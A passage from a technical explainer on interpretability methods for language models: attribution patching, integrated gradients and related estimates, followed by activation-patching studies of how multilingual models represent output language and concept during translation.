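$$M(z_1) - M(z_0) = (z_1 - z_0)\cdot\nabla M(z_0) + \text{second-order and higher terms}$$

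Attribution patching keeps only the first term, and so assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial slope. To estimate noising instead, the researcher takes the gradient in the clean run and reverses the difference, which gives $(z_0 - z_1)\cdot\nabla M(z_1)$. Either estimate requires two forward passes to record the two sets of activations and one backward pass for the whole model, plus one multiplication per component.

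The saving is largest for edges, the connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*), and patching them separately takes one run per edge for each pair of prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every edge by attribution patching and kept those with the largest estimates. They compared the result with ACDC, an algorithm that prunes edges by actually patching them. On two of three tasks, their method was better at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

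It did so even though its estimates of individual patches were poor. In a small model that completes documentation for Python code, Syed and colleagues plotted the estimates against the true patching effects and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. When they moved one badly estimated edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the change in the score levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. Rough estimates can evidently be good enough to find many of the important edges, but a claim about one particular edge requires measuring its patching effect directly.

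### What goes wrong when a score flattens

A one-variable function shows the problem in its simplest form. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use

$$M(z) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - z)$$

This rises with slope 1 until $z = 1$ and then stays at 1. Suppose an activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run.

| Method | Calculation | Effect of the component |
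|---|---|---|
| Actual patch | $M(2) - M(0)$ | 1 |
| Gradient at the clean end | $2 \times 0$ | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted end | $2 \times 1$ | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | $2 \times$ average slope of ½ | 1 |

The estimate of 0 is a worse error than the estimate of 2, because a component with a score of 0 never reaches the shortlist. A component with an inflated score does reach it, and a real patch will then correct the score.

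Probabilities flatten in the same way once "nuage" is almost certain. KL divergence from the clean run is the extreme case. In the unpatched clean run it is 0, its minimum, so its gradient with respect to every activation is zero and attribution patching assigns no importance to anything. Syed and colleagues avoided KL divergence for this reason.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one end with the average slope along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues define it for the inputs of a network. Let $F$ be the output, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of whatever the researcher wants to explain. The attribution to the $i$-th entry of the input is

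$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, with all its entries changing at once. The integral is the average of the derivative along this line, and the factor in front is the distance the entry moves.

The attributions add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness:

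$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This follows from the chain rule. At any point on the line, the rate at which $F$ changes with $\alpha$ is the sum of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ over all entries, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. The flattening example has only one input, so that input receives the whole change of 1. By completeness, if only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input gets a non-zero attribution, whereas its ordinary gradient can be zero.

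Computers approximate the integral with a sum over $n$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $n = 5$ in the example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. With 25 points it is 0.96. Because of completeness, the researcher can check the estimate by comparing the sum of the attributions with the real change in output, and add more points if they disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the two within 5% of each other. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

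### Which source words matter

Integrated gradients was first used in translation to attribute outputs to source words. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to an English–German system built on an LSTM, a type of network that predates the transformer. For "good morning ladies and gentlemen", they attributed the probability of each word in "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren" to the English words. "Und" depended mostly on "and", and "Morgen" on "morning". The network was so non-linear that they needed 100 to 1,000 points to approximate the integral.

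He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, tested such scores more systematically on dedicated translation systems. They used 300 points to compute how much each source word contributed to each output word, then added up the contributions into one importance score per source word. If the scores are right, damaging the highest-ranked words should damage the translation most. They tested this by deleting words, blanking out their embeddings or replacing them with other words of the same grammatical class.

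In Chinese–English translation, damaging the five words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the BLEU score over 4 points more than damaging five random words, and about 1 point more than damaging words chosen by the system's attention weights. Integrated gradients also outperformed attention for English–French and English–Japanese, in both directions.

Erasure, which blanks one word at a time and records the loss in BLEU, performed closest to integrated gradients. It was better at identifying the single most important word, but integrated gradients was better at identifying two or more. The losses from removing words one by one evidently don't add up to the loss from removing them together, and the same problem occurs with internal components.

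He and colleagues also used the scores to detect words that the system had failed to translate. At the best of three cut-offs, integrated gradients reached an F1 score of 0.34, compared with 0.19 for erasure and 0.12 for attention. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged words that are real errors, so 0.34 is an improvement but still low. In idioms, a word without a counterpart in the translation is not always an error. "Skin" has no counterpart in "Il a survécu de justesse", but the translation is correct.

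### From source words to components

Attribution to source words treats the model as a single function. It can show that "nuage" depends on "cloud", but not which heads and MLPs produce that dependence. To score components, a researcher needs the derivative with respect to an internal activation, and there is more than one way to integrate it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish three:

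- Conductance moves the input embeddings from baseline to actual value. At every step, it multiplies the gradient at the component by the amount the component's activation has just changed, and adds up the products.
- The "inputs" version also moves the embeddings, but averages the gradients first and multiplies by the component's total change at the end.
- The "activations" version leaves the embeddings alone and moves the internal activation itself.

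Conductance and the inputs version can give different results. Suppose a component computes $y = x^2$, the output is $M = y^2$, and $x$ moves from 0 to 1. The output changes by 1, and conductance gives the component exactly 1. The inputs version multiplies the average gradient along the path by the total change in $y$. The gradient is $2y = 2x^2$, which averages ⅔, and $y$ changes by 1, so the component gets ⅔. The results differ because $y$ changes slowly at first and quickly later, while the average weights every part of the path equally. Arora and colleagues consider the inputs version a reasonable approximation if the component changes at a fairly constant rate.

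When only one activation changes, its integrated gradient exactly equals the effect of patching it, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Computing the effect this way is pointless, though, because it takes several passes and one patched run measures the effect directly. Integrated gradients saves work only when many activations change together, and it then divides their joint effect among them.

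The integrated-gradients variant of attribution patching that circuit researchers commonly use comes from Hanna and colleagues and is of the inputs type. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, its score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{n}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on those prompts, and the derivative is with respect to the input of $v$. $L$ is a loss, the negative of the usual score. Hanna and colleagues use $n = 5$. In the cloud prompt, if each noun is one token, the noun's embedding would be one fifth "cloud" and four fifths "lemon" in the first run, two fifths "cloud" and three fifths "lemon" in the second, and so on. The blended prompts also solve the problem with KL divergence, because the gradient is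 no longer zero when the input differs from the clean one.

They compared this variant with plain attribution patching and with actual patching of every edge, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For each method, they built circuits from the top edges and measured their faithfulness with corrupted activations on all other edges. The circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. On the task of naming a capital's country, their faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching underestimated the importance of the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and its circuits did not work at all below 1,000 edges.

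Neither gradient method always matched real patching. In the "Mary and John" task, real patching soon found circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 with the logit difference as the score. Integrated gradients also didn't consistently predict the size of individual patches' effects more accurately than the plain method. Hanna and colleagues attribute its advantage to how it ranks the few most important edges. Its top 50 or so edges agreed better with those from real patching than the plain method's did, but further down the list its agreement was no better.

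### Two functions that integrated gradients cannot tell apart

Even a perfectly computed integral can hide how components work together. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of two components, both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and compare

$$M = ab \qquad\text{and}\qquad M = a + b - ab$$

The first function needs both components, as when a translation requires a concept and an output language, while the second needs only one, as when two heads carry the same information. They are smooth versions of the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to interpret patching. Both scores rise from 0 to 1 as $(a, b)$ moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

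On the straight path, $a = b = \alpha$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $b = \alpha$ for the first function and $1 - b = 1 - \alpha$ for the second. Both derivatives average ½ over the path, and the same is true for $b$.

| | $M = ab$ | $M = a + b - ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradient of each component | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain from inserting one clean value into the corrupted run | 0 | 1 |
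| Loss from removing one clean value from the clean run | 1 | 0 |

Patching in both directions completely separates the two cases, but its individual effects don't add up to the joint change. The two separate insertions gain a total of 0 for the first function and 2 for the second, although the joint change is 1 in both. Integrated gradients must divide that 1 between the components, and each gets half because their roles are symmetrical. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

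Plain attribution patching is more accurate here. The gradient at $(0,0)$ is 0 for the first function and 1 for the second, and at $(1,1)$ these values are swapped. The estimates at the two ends match all four patching results because each function is a straight line in $a$ when $b$ is fixed. Averaging along the path protects against flattening, but it also removes the difference between the ends. A researcher who suspects that two heads duplicate each other should compute the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends separately, as well as averaging between them.

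### The baseline and the path from it

Integrated gradients are computed relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what they measure. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero, such as a black image. For text, they use all-zero embeddings. No real word has such an embedding, but they argue that training leaves unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit.

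With a zero baseline, the attributions for "nuage" cover everything that makes the model produce that word: the noun, the French label, the examples and the punctuation. With the lemon prompt as the baseline, only the noun differs between the two prompts, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every other input and the noun receives the entire difference in output. For components, the baseline determines which ones can show an effect, as the corrupted prompt does in patching.

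The points between baseline and input can also cause problems, because the model has never processed anything like them. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined the path from zero embeddings in Llama 3.2. Near the start, where $\alpha$ is about 0.01 and all the token embeddings are close to zero, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. The paper attributes this to "attention sinks", in which many heads attend to the start of the text whatever it contains. Midway along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. In a sentence that mentions Columbia, these effects hid the influence of "Columbia" on the predicted word "liberal", which a single gradient at the real input showed clearly.

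Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes German–English translation with six models. They set the embeddings of each method's highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how far the probability of the right English word fell. Multiplying each embedding by its gradient at the real input, which takes one backward pass, did about as well as integrated gradients with 20 points in three models, better in two and worse in one. In the last of these, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, integrated gradients beat every other method, including Liu and colleagues' own. But the lead disappeared when they replaced the tokens with padding instead of zeros. Integrated gradients also used zero embeddings as its baseline, which may have favoured it in the original test.

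The objection applies most strongly to a path that starts from blank text and gradually introduces every word. The path from "lemon" to "cloud" changes only one embedding in the prompt, but a point halfway between the two nouns still corresponds to no word. For input words, Sanyal and Ren proposed a discretized version of integrated gradients in 2021, which replaces the straight line with a series of points close to the embeddings of real words. This is harder to do inside the network, where there is no fixed vocabulary of valid activations.

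Another option is to use no integration path, as Arora and colleagues do. Their work on neuron-level circuits can sometimes be used to defend gradient attribution, but not integrated gradients, which they describe as noisy in deep models and computationally demanding to calculate accurately. They instead use RelP, which runs the model normally and changes only the backward pass, where it treats attention weights, normalisation factors and the gates inside the MLPs as constants. What remains is nearly linear, so one backward pass is enough. Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice.

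For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough for a nearly perfect circuit, and RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all settings. The results were less clear on a separate benchmark of five tasks, with whole heads and MLPs as the units. The scores below measure how far circuits of different sizes deviate from the full model, averaged over the tasks, so lower is better.

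| Method of scoring edges | Average deviation |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs version | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, activations version | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.08 |

Plain attribution patching did as well as RelP and slightly better than either form of integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small had a different result, so whether averaging along a path helps seems to depend on the model and the task.

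RelP has limitations too. It holds attention weights constant, so it gives a component no credit for changing where later heads attend. In the flattening example, an analogous rule would still give 0 at the clean end, where the gate is closed. The halving rule, like integrated gradients, gives 0.5 to each component of $M = ab$ at $(1,1)$, measured from zero.

### Detecting unreliable estimates

It would help to know in advance which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep one more term of the Taylor expansion. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the improved estimate is

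$$\nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slope itself changes. The matrix is far too large to compute in full, but the product $H\delta$ takes only one extra backward pass. The second term divided by the first, ignoring signs, is their reliability score. A value near 0 suggests that the linear estimate is sound, and a value near 1 that the error may be as large as the estimate.

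For example, the function $M(z) = z - z^2/4$ is a rounded version of the flattening curve. It also rises from 0 at $z = 0$ to 1 at $z = 2$, with a slope of 1 at the start and 0 at the end. From the corrupted end, the linear estimate is again 2. The second derivative is −½ everywhere, so the correction is $\tfrac12 \times (-\tfrac12) \times 2^2 = -1$ and the improved estimate is 1, which is exact. The reliability score is ½, which matches the linear estimate's error of half its own size. The method would fail on the original function, which has a sharp corner, because the second derivative is 0 at both ends and so the correction is 0. Zhang and Wang assume that the score is smooth along the path, which is reasonable for most current models because their non-linearities are rounded.

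They found that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the curvature of the patched component's own non-linearity. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's curvature and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting for the component's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

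For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task on the same model. They suggest computing linear estimates for all components and correcting only those with poor reliability scores.

The correction applies to patches of one component at a time. In $M = ab$ and $M = a + b - ab$, each component's own second derivative is 0. The linear estimates of the single patches are therefore exact, and the correction adds nothing. Where such an estimate is 0, as for $ab$ at the corrupted end, the reliability score is undefined. The method then flags the component automatically, but the correction leaves its estimate at 0. The mixed derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$ captures their interaction. Zhang and Wang note that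 the number of such terms grows with the square of the number of components, so computing them all is impractical.

### Screening attention heads in context-aware translation

The usual solution is to use gradients to choose what to test, and then test it. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, September 2026) takes this approach. It studies words that a model can translate correctly only with context. For instance, English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence.

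Maka and colleagues give the model several versions of the translation that differ in one word and check whether the right version gets the highest probability. To test whether a head can help, they force it to put 99% of the ambiguous word's attention on the clue, or do the same for a similar connection, and see whether accuracy rises. A model has thousands of combinations of heads and connections, and each needs a separate evaluation.

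They therefore first rank the combinations by the ordinary gradient, not the integrated one, with respect to the attention weights, averaged over the dataset. In most cases, they then force the attention for only the top 3% of combinations, which reduces the computation by more than 96%. This lets them cover 50 scenarios across four models, with translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian.

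To validate the ranking, they tested every combination in several settings and measured average precision, which is 1 if all the combinations that really help are at the top of the list. Average precision ranged from 0.45 to 0.68 when the score compared the right word with the wrong ones, but was below 0.04 in six of seven settings when the score was the probability of the right word alone. This is probably because a comparison cancels out whatever raises every candidate equally, which is also the reason to prefer the logit difference in patching.

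Averaging the gradient over examples also mattered. As Maka and colleagues raised a head's attention from 1% to 99%, the gradient often changed sign on individual examples, while its average over the dataset changed steadily. A gradient from a single sentence would therefore be a poor basis for choosing which head to test.

Some heads helped with several connections, languages and kinds of ambiguity. Others already attended strongly to the relevant words but made no measurable difference. For two such heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, Maka and colleagues varied this attention from 1% to 99%, and accuracy stayed within the margin of error. They suggest that the models have developed redundancies, so other heads attending to the same words make up for the loss.

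The result could mean that the head is redundant or that its attention doesn't affect the choice of word. Suppressing two heads together could distinguish these explanations. In the function $M = a + b - ab$, removing either component alone leaves $M$ at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Similarly, if two heads duplicate each other, suppressing both should lower accuracy even though suppressing either one alone does not.

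For the same reasons, each candidate on a gradient-based shortlist needs a real patch in both directions, and suspected duplicates need to be patched together. A flattened score can hide an important component, so a random sample of the components left off the shortlist should be patched too. This takes little compute and gives an idea of how many important ones are missing from the shortlist.

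## Which language and which concept: patching word translations

Most of the evidence on whether a model represents a word's concept separately from the output language comes from patching word translations. Dumas and colleagues ran the central experiments on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from 2023. They patched the whole residual stream at one position rather than single heads, using pairs of prompts that differ in both concept and output language.

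### Lemon, limone, libro

In Dumas and colleagues' main example, the donor prompt asks for an Italian translation of the German word for "book" and ends with `Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "`. The recipient prompt asks for a Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon" and ends with `Français: "citron" - 中文: "`. Both have the same five-example format as the cloud prompt. Dumas and colleagues copied the donor's residual stream at the last position into the recipient run, one layer at a time, and tracked four answers, "lemon" and "book" in both Chinese and Italian. They took the valid words for each answer from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and scored the answer by the total probability of those words' first tokens. They discarded pairs of concepts whose sets of first tokens overlapped, because a shared token would have counted towards two answers.

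Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, the most likely answer depended on the patched layer as follows.

| Patched layer | Answer | Language from | Concept from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (Chinese, "lemon") | recipient | recipient |
| 12–16 | limone (Italian, "lemon") | donor | recipient |
| 17–31 | libro (Italian, "book") | donor | donor |

A patch after layer 14, for example, gives the result in the middle row. The vector at the last position now comes from the German–Italian run, but all the other positions still belong to the French–Chinese run, and the later layers can read from them. Since the answer is "limone", the vector must already have contained the instruction to answer in Italian, and no later layer replaced it with Chinese. The vector did not yet contain the concept, so the later layers took it from "citron". From about layer 17, the vector contains both, and the answer is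 "libro". The Chinese word for "book" never became likely, as one would expect if the language enters the vector before the concept.

This is only the order in which the information reaches the last position. The model could compute the meaning of "citron" at that word's position many layers earlier.

Dumas and colleagues also examined what the last position contains before layer 12. They used donor prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, so that there was nothing to translate. Patching from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not lower the probability of the Chinese word for "lemon". When the donor contained only a label and an open quotation mark, with no examples, that probability began to fall at layer 4. They conclude that in these early layers the vector comes to mark where an answer belongs but does not yet specify the language.

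### How general the order is

The "limone" stage was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that the language and the concept arrive closer together in these models.

The order is even more complicated for whole sentences. *Language Defaults Before Content* uses sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. It patches the vector at the last position of the good run into the bad run while the model produces the first token, then lets the model write the rest of the translation without patching. It repeats each patch with a vector from an unrelated sentence and with the average vector over all the good runs. If these work just as well, the patch is not supplying the content of the sentence.

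In Gemma 3 4B, when the good run translated into English, patches from about layer 16 switched the output to English. At layer 16 they raised chrF++, a score for overlap with a reference translation, by 28.5 points. Patches from an unrelated sentence produced the same gain, and patches from the matching sentence began to do better only at layer 17. For languages such as Chinese and Hindi, the switch mostly happened at layers 22 to 24, and in fewer than half of the outputs. The other two models showed the same three stages, though less sharply in Llama.

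| Layer at which the patch first supplies | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English as the output language | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| The content of the sentence | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| A choice between close relatives, such as Swedish and Norwegian | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The last row is based on few cases. In Gemma, patching from a Swedish run into a Norwegian run switched at most 12% of outputs to Swedish.

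So "language before concept" holds for a default towards English, but the choice of a particular language can come after the content. This need not contradict the result for "limone". In Gemma, the early group also included other well-resourced languages written in the Latin alphabet, and Italian fits that description. If Dumas and colleagues had patched from a Chinese prompt into an Italian one, the language might have switched later.

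The order also depends on what counts as the concept. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched activations between languages for prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". They found that the last position encodes first the relation, here "capital of", and then the output language, after which the model retrieves the answer. Like Dumas and colleagues, they describe this order as different from the one in translation. But the findings are more similar than this suggests, because the relation specifies the task and the content of the answer still comes after the language.

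### Word order as a separate stage

In September 2026, *Separating Syntax from Language* divided the language stage in two. In its main example, the recipient prompt gives the English sentence "I saw the green car" and an unfinished French translation, "J'ai vu la". The donor prompt gives "I saw the red chair" and an unfinished Dutch translation, "Ik zag de". The next word is the noun "voiture" in French and the adjective "rode" in Dutch. The prompts therefore differ in word order, language and concept, and each of the eight combinations of these corresponds to a different next word.

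In Llama 3 8B, the answer was still "voiture", French for "car", after patching an early layer. From layer 14 it was "verte", French for "green", which kept the recipient's language and concept but gave the adjective instead of the noun. From layer 17 it was "groene", Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 "rode", Dutch for "red". As the patched layer moved later, the donor's word order took effect first, then its language, and finally its concept.

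A second method, the logit lens, gave similar results. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream of an earlier layer to see which tokens that layer already favours. When Llama 3 translated "the red apple" from German into French, its middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red", matching French word order, in which the noun comes first.

The paper tested three models on three constructions: adjectives and nouns, verbs and objects, and modal verbs. The stages came in the same order in eight of the nine combinations, but the first stage, word order, had a weak effect. For adjectives and nouns in Llama 3, the largest average rise in probability was 0.09 for words that took only the donor's word order, 0.21 for words that also took its language, and 0.55 for words that took all three. In mGPT, the smallest model, the effect of word order alone rounded to zero for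 two constructions, although both are among those eight combinations. On 27 natural sentences, Llama 3 did not show word order as a separate stage.

The experiment also doesn't show what the early signal is. "Verte" could appear because the model is following an abstract rule that adjectives come first, or because the patched vector points to the next source word to translate, the one right after "the". Both English sentences have their adjective there, so a pointer copied from the Dutch run would select "green" in the French run. A donor sentence with its adjective elsewhere could help distinguish the two explanations.

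Another result does favour a language-independent signal. The paper replaced the output of a single attention head with its average over prompts for a different target language. The replacement generally shifted the balance between noun and adjective more when the two languages had different word orders, and it barely affected which language the model used. But the shifts were small, and they did not appear in two of the three models when the recipient's target language was German.

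### One concept or a mixture of languages

Dumas and colleagues consider two hypotheses consistent with the "limone" result. The first is that the model represents the concept independently of any language and then expresses it in the output language. The second is that the concept can't be separated from French in the model's representation of "citron", and the model applies a mapping specific to French and Chinese.

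They first checked that a patch could produce the missing combination, "book" in Chinese. They moved the patch from the final quotation mark to the last token of the word to be translated. There they overwrote the residual stream at a chosen layer and every later layer, because the concept reaches the last position over several layers. "Book" in Chinese was then very likely as long as the patch began no later than layer 15, about the layer where the concept reaches the last position in the first experiment. Both hypotheses predict this result, since under the second the model could apply its German–Chinese mapping to the German vector.

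To separate the hypotheses, they averaged the vectors for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages. Suppose that the vector for a concept in language $\ell_i$ is a sum of two independent parts, $c$ for the concept and $v_{\ell_i}$ for the language. The average over $k$ languages is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c + v_{\ell_i}) = c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_{\ell_i}$$

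Averaging across languages mixes the language information but preserves the concept. If concept and language are inseparable, there is no common part to preserve, and the average should be a mixture that no language-specific mapping can use.

Patching in the average vector gave "book" in Chinese a higher probability than patching in a vector from a single prompt. Averaging across languages also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was deliberately trained to be multilingual. Dumas and colleagues take this as evidence for the first hypothesis and compare the average to a majority vote among languages.

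### Other reasons why an average could help

Averaging also reduces noise, which could improve a translation even if the concept is not independent of language. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged vectors for "Buch" from five German–Italian prompts that differed only in their worked examples. This did not improve the translation, so the benefit of averaging across languages doesn't come from smoothing out the effects of the examples. But the word was always "Buch", so the benefit might come from averaging over different words, whether or not they are from different languages. Averaging over several synonyms in one language would test this.

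The main test may also have leaked the answer. Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from a prompt containing the Chinese word for "book".

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the test on EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and avoided this problem by leaving English and both languages of the recipient prompt out of the average. For French–English translation, for example, they averaged over 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. They used 398 nouns, many of them abstract, and counted a translation as correct only if the model produced the whole expected word, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. For most language pairs, patching in the average gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones. Patching from a single prompt in the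 same language pair did no better than ordinary translation, and sometimes did worse.

Some of the improvement came from resolving ambiguous words rather than from a better representation of the concept. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" without a patch and as "attorney", the expected answer, when patched with the average. Other languages have separate words for the two meanings, so averaging favours the meaning their words share. The model also copied French "tour" unchanged into English until the patch made it write "tower". These cases suggest that the model can use a meaning gathered from other languages, but they don't show that patching improves the translation of words whose meaning was already clear.

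A more serious alternative is that the shared representation is English. If a model converts every word into something close to its English equivalent, vectors from different languages will be similar, and their average will be a cleaner version of the English one. The model could then map that English representation to the Chinese word. The averaging test can't distinguish an English representation from a language-neutral one.

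Some evidence suggests an English influence. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 translating "fleur" into Chinese, and found "flower" in the middle layers before the Chinese word appeared. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, work better when computed from English text than from text in the language the model is using. But *Do Llamas Work in English?* interprets the English tokens as a bias within an abstract concept space, not as a hidden translation into English. The logit lens can only represent a vector as vocabulary tokens, so a language-neutral concept that lies closest to an English word will look English.

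Körner and colleagues tested more directly whether the shared representation is simply English, by also taking donor vectors from a prompt in which the model copies English words. If it were, these donors should have worked best. For translation into Chinese and Russian, they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. But the English donors were generally stronger in OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is almost entirely English. Llama 2, the model Dumas and colleagues used for their main results, was also trained mostly on English, so an English-like shared representation is harder to rule out in that model.

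How much the languages share also varies with training. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures this sharing with the same kind of patch. In its bilingual English–Japanese models, the donor's concept appeared in 39.8% of Japanese–English translations after ordinary training and in 58.8% after training with translated summaries.

A vector can represent a fully shared concept and still contain information about the language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, took Spanish, Portuguese and French versions of the same sentences and averaged the token vectors in each sentence. In the first, middle and last layers of Llama 3.2 1B, at least 98% of sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the average for either of the others. This fits the sum $c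 + v_{\ell_i}$, where language and concept are both present as separate terms, but it counts against describing the middle layers as language-free.

### Definitions, scripts and harder concepts

The averaged vectors can also lead the model to define a concept, not just select the first token of its translation. Dumas and colleagues gave the model a list of words with dictionary definitions, such as "apple" followed by "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin". They then replaced the vector of the last word with an average for a different concept and let the model write a definition. They used a separate model that compares sentence meanings to score how similar the result was to BabelNet's definitions. Definitions written with the patched averages scored at least as well as those written from the word itself. Vectors taken from translation prompts worked about as well as vectors taken from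 definition prompts, so the information they contain isn't specific to translation. The similarity score is a coarse test, though, because a definition can score high while missing a detail.

*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain et al., 2025) used the same patching method to compare scripts. The donor prompts translated Hindi words into Italian, with the Hindi written in either its own script or the Latin alphabet. The recipient prompt translated a different concept from Malayalam into Italian. In Gemma 2 9B, the donor's concept was almost equally likely to appear with either script, whichever layer the patch began at. The same was true of averages over several Indian languages. The KL divergence between the results for the two scripts was below 0.01, so the concept the model takes from a word seems to depend very little on its script.

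Script matters more on the output side. With the logit lens, Saji and colleagues found Latin spellings of the coming word in the last layers, before the native script appeared, in six of the seven languages they measured (all but Chinese). These spellings were rare at the first token of a word and more common at the last, where they appeared in up to about a fifth of cases in a given layer. Saji and colleagues describe them as a bridge between concepts and native script. But they did not test whether removing the spellings made the translation worse, so the spellings may be a by-product that translation does not depend on.

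All of these concept-patching experiments use single words. Dumas and colleagues took theirs from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, so every language probably has a word for each. They did not test concepts tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Most other languages have no equivalent word, so there would be little to average. Idioms pose a different problem because the patch replaces the vector at the end of one word, but an idiom's meaning depends on several words together.

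## Finding the attention heads that translation depends on

Patching the residual stream shows the layers at which the output language and the concept reach the last position, but not which components bring them there. Attention heads are the obvious candidates, because only they move information between positions. Several groups have searched for the heads that translation depends on, and each found a small set that matters far more than the rest, though the sets overlap only partly. Each group compared translation with something different, so any description of what the heads do has to include the comparison.

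### Words with and without a target language

The "Nothing" prompts come from *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, final version 2025), a study of Llama 2 7B. Its word lists contain 139 Chinese, 120 German, 115 Russian and 118 French words. Zhang and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model answers correctly, then used path patching to insert each head's output from a "Nothing" prompt into the run on the matching translation prompt. They measured how much the correct word's logit changed, as a percentage of its original value, and called a head crucial if the change exceeded 1%.

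Percentage change is an awkward unit for logits, because they have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every logit would leave all the probabilities the same, but it would turn a 2% change in a logit of 10 into a 1% change in a logit of 20. The score also doesn't compare the right word with a wrong one, so a head that raises the logits of all Chinese words equally counts as much as one that raises only the right word's logit.

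Fewer than 5% of the heads passed the threshold, mostly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. The head with the largest effect was head 8 in layer 31, the last layer (counting from 0). Language pairs with the same source or target language had more than 60% of their crucial heads in common, as did the two directions of a single pair.

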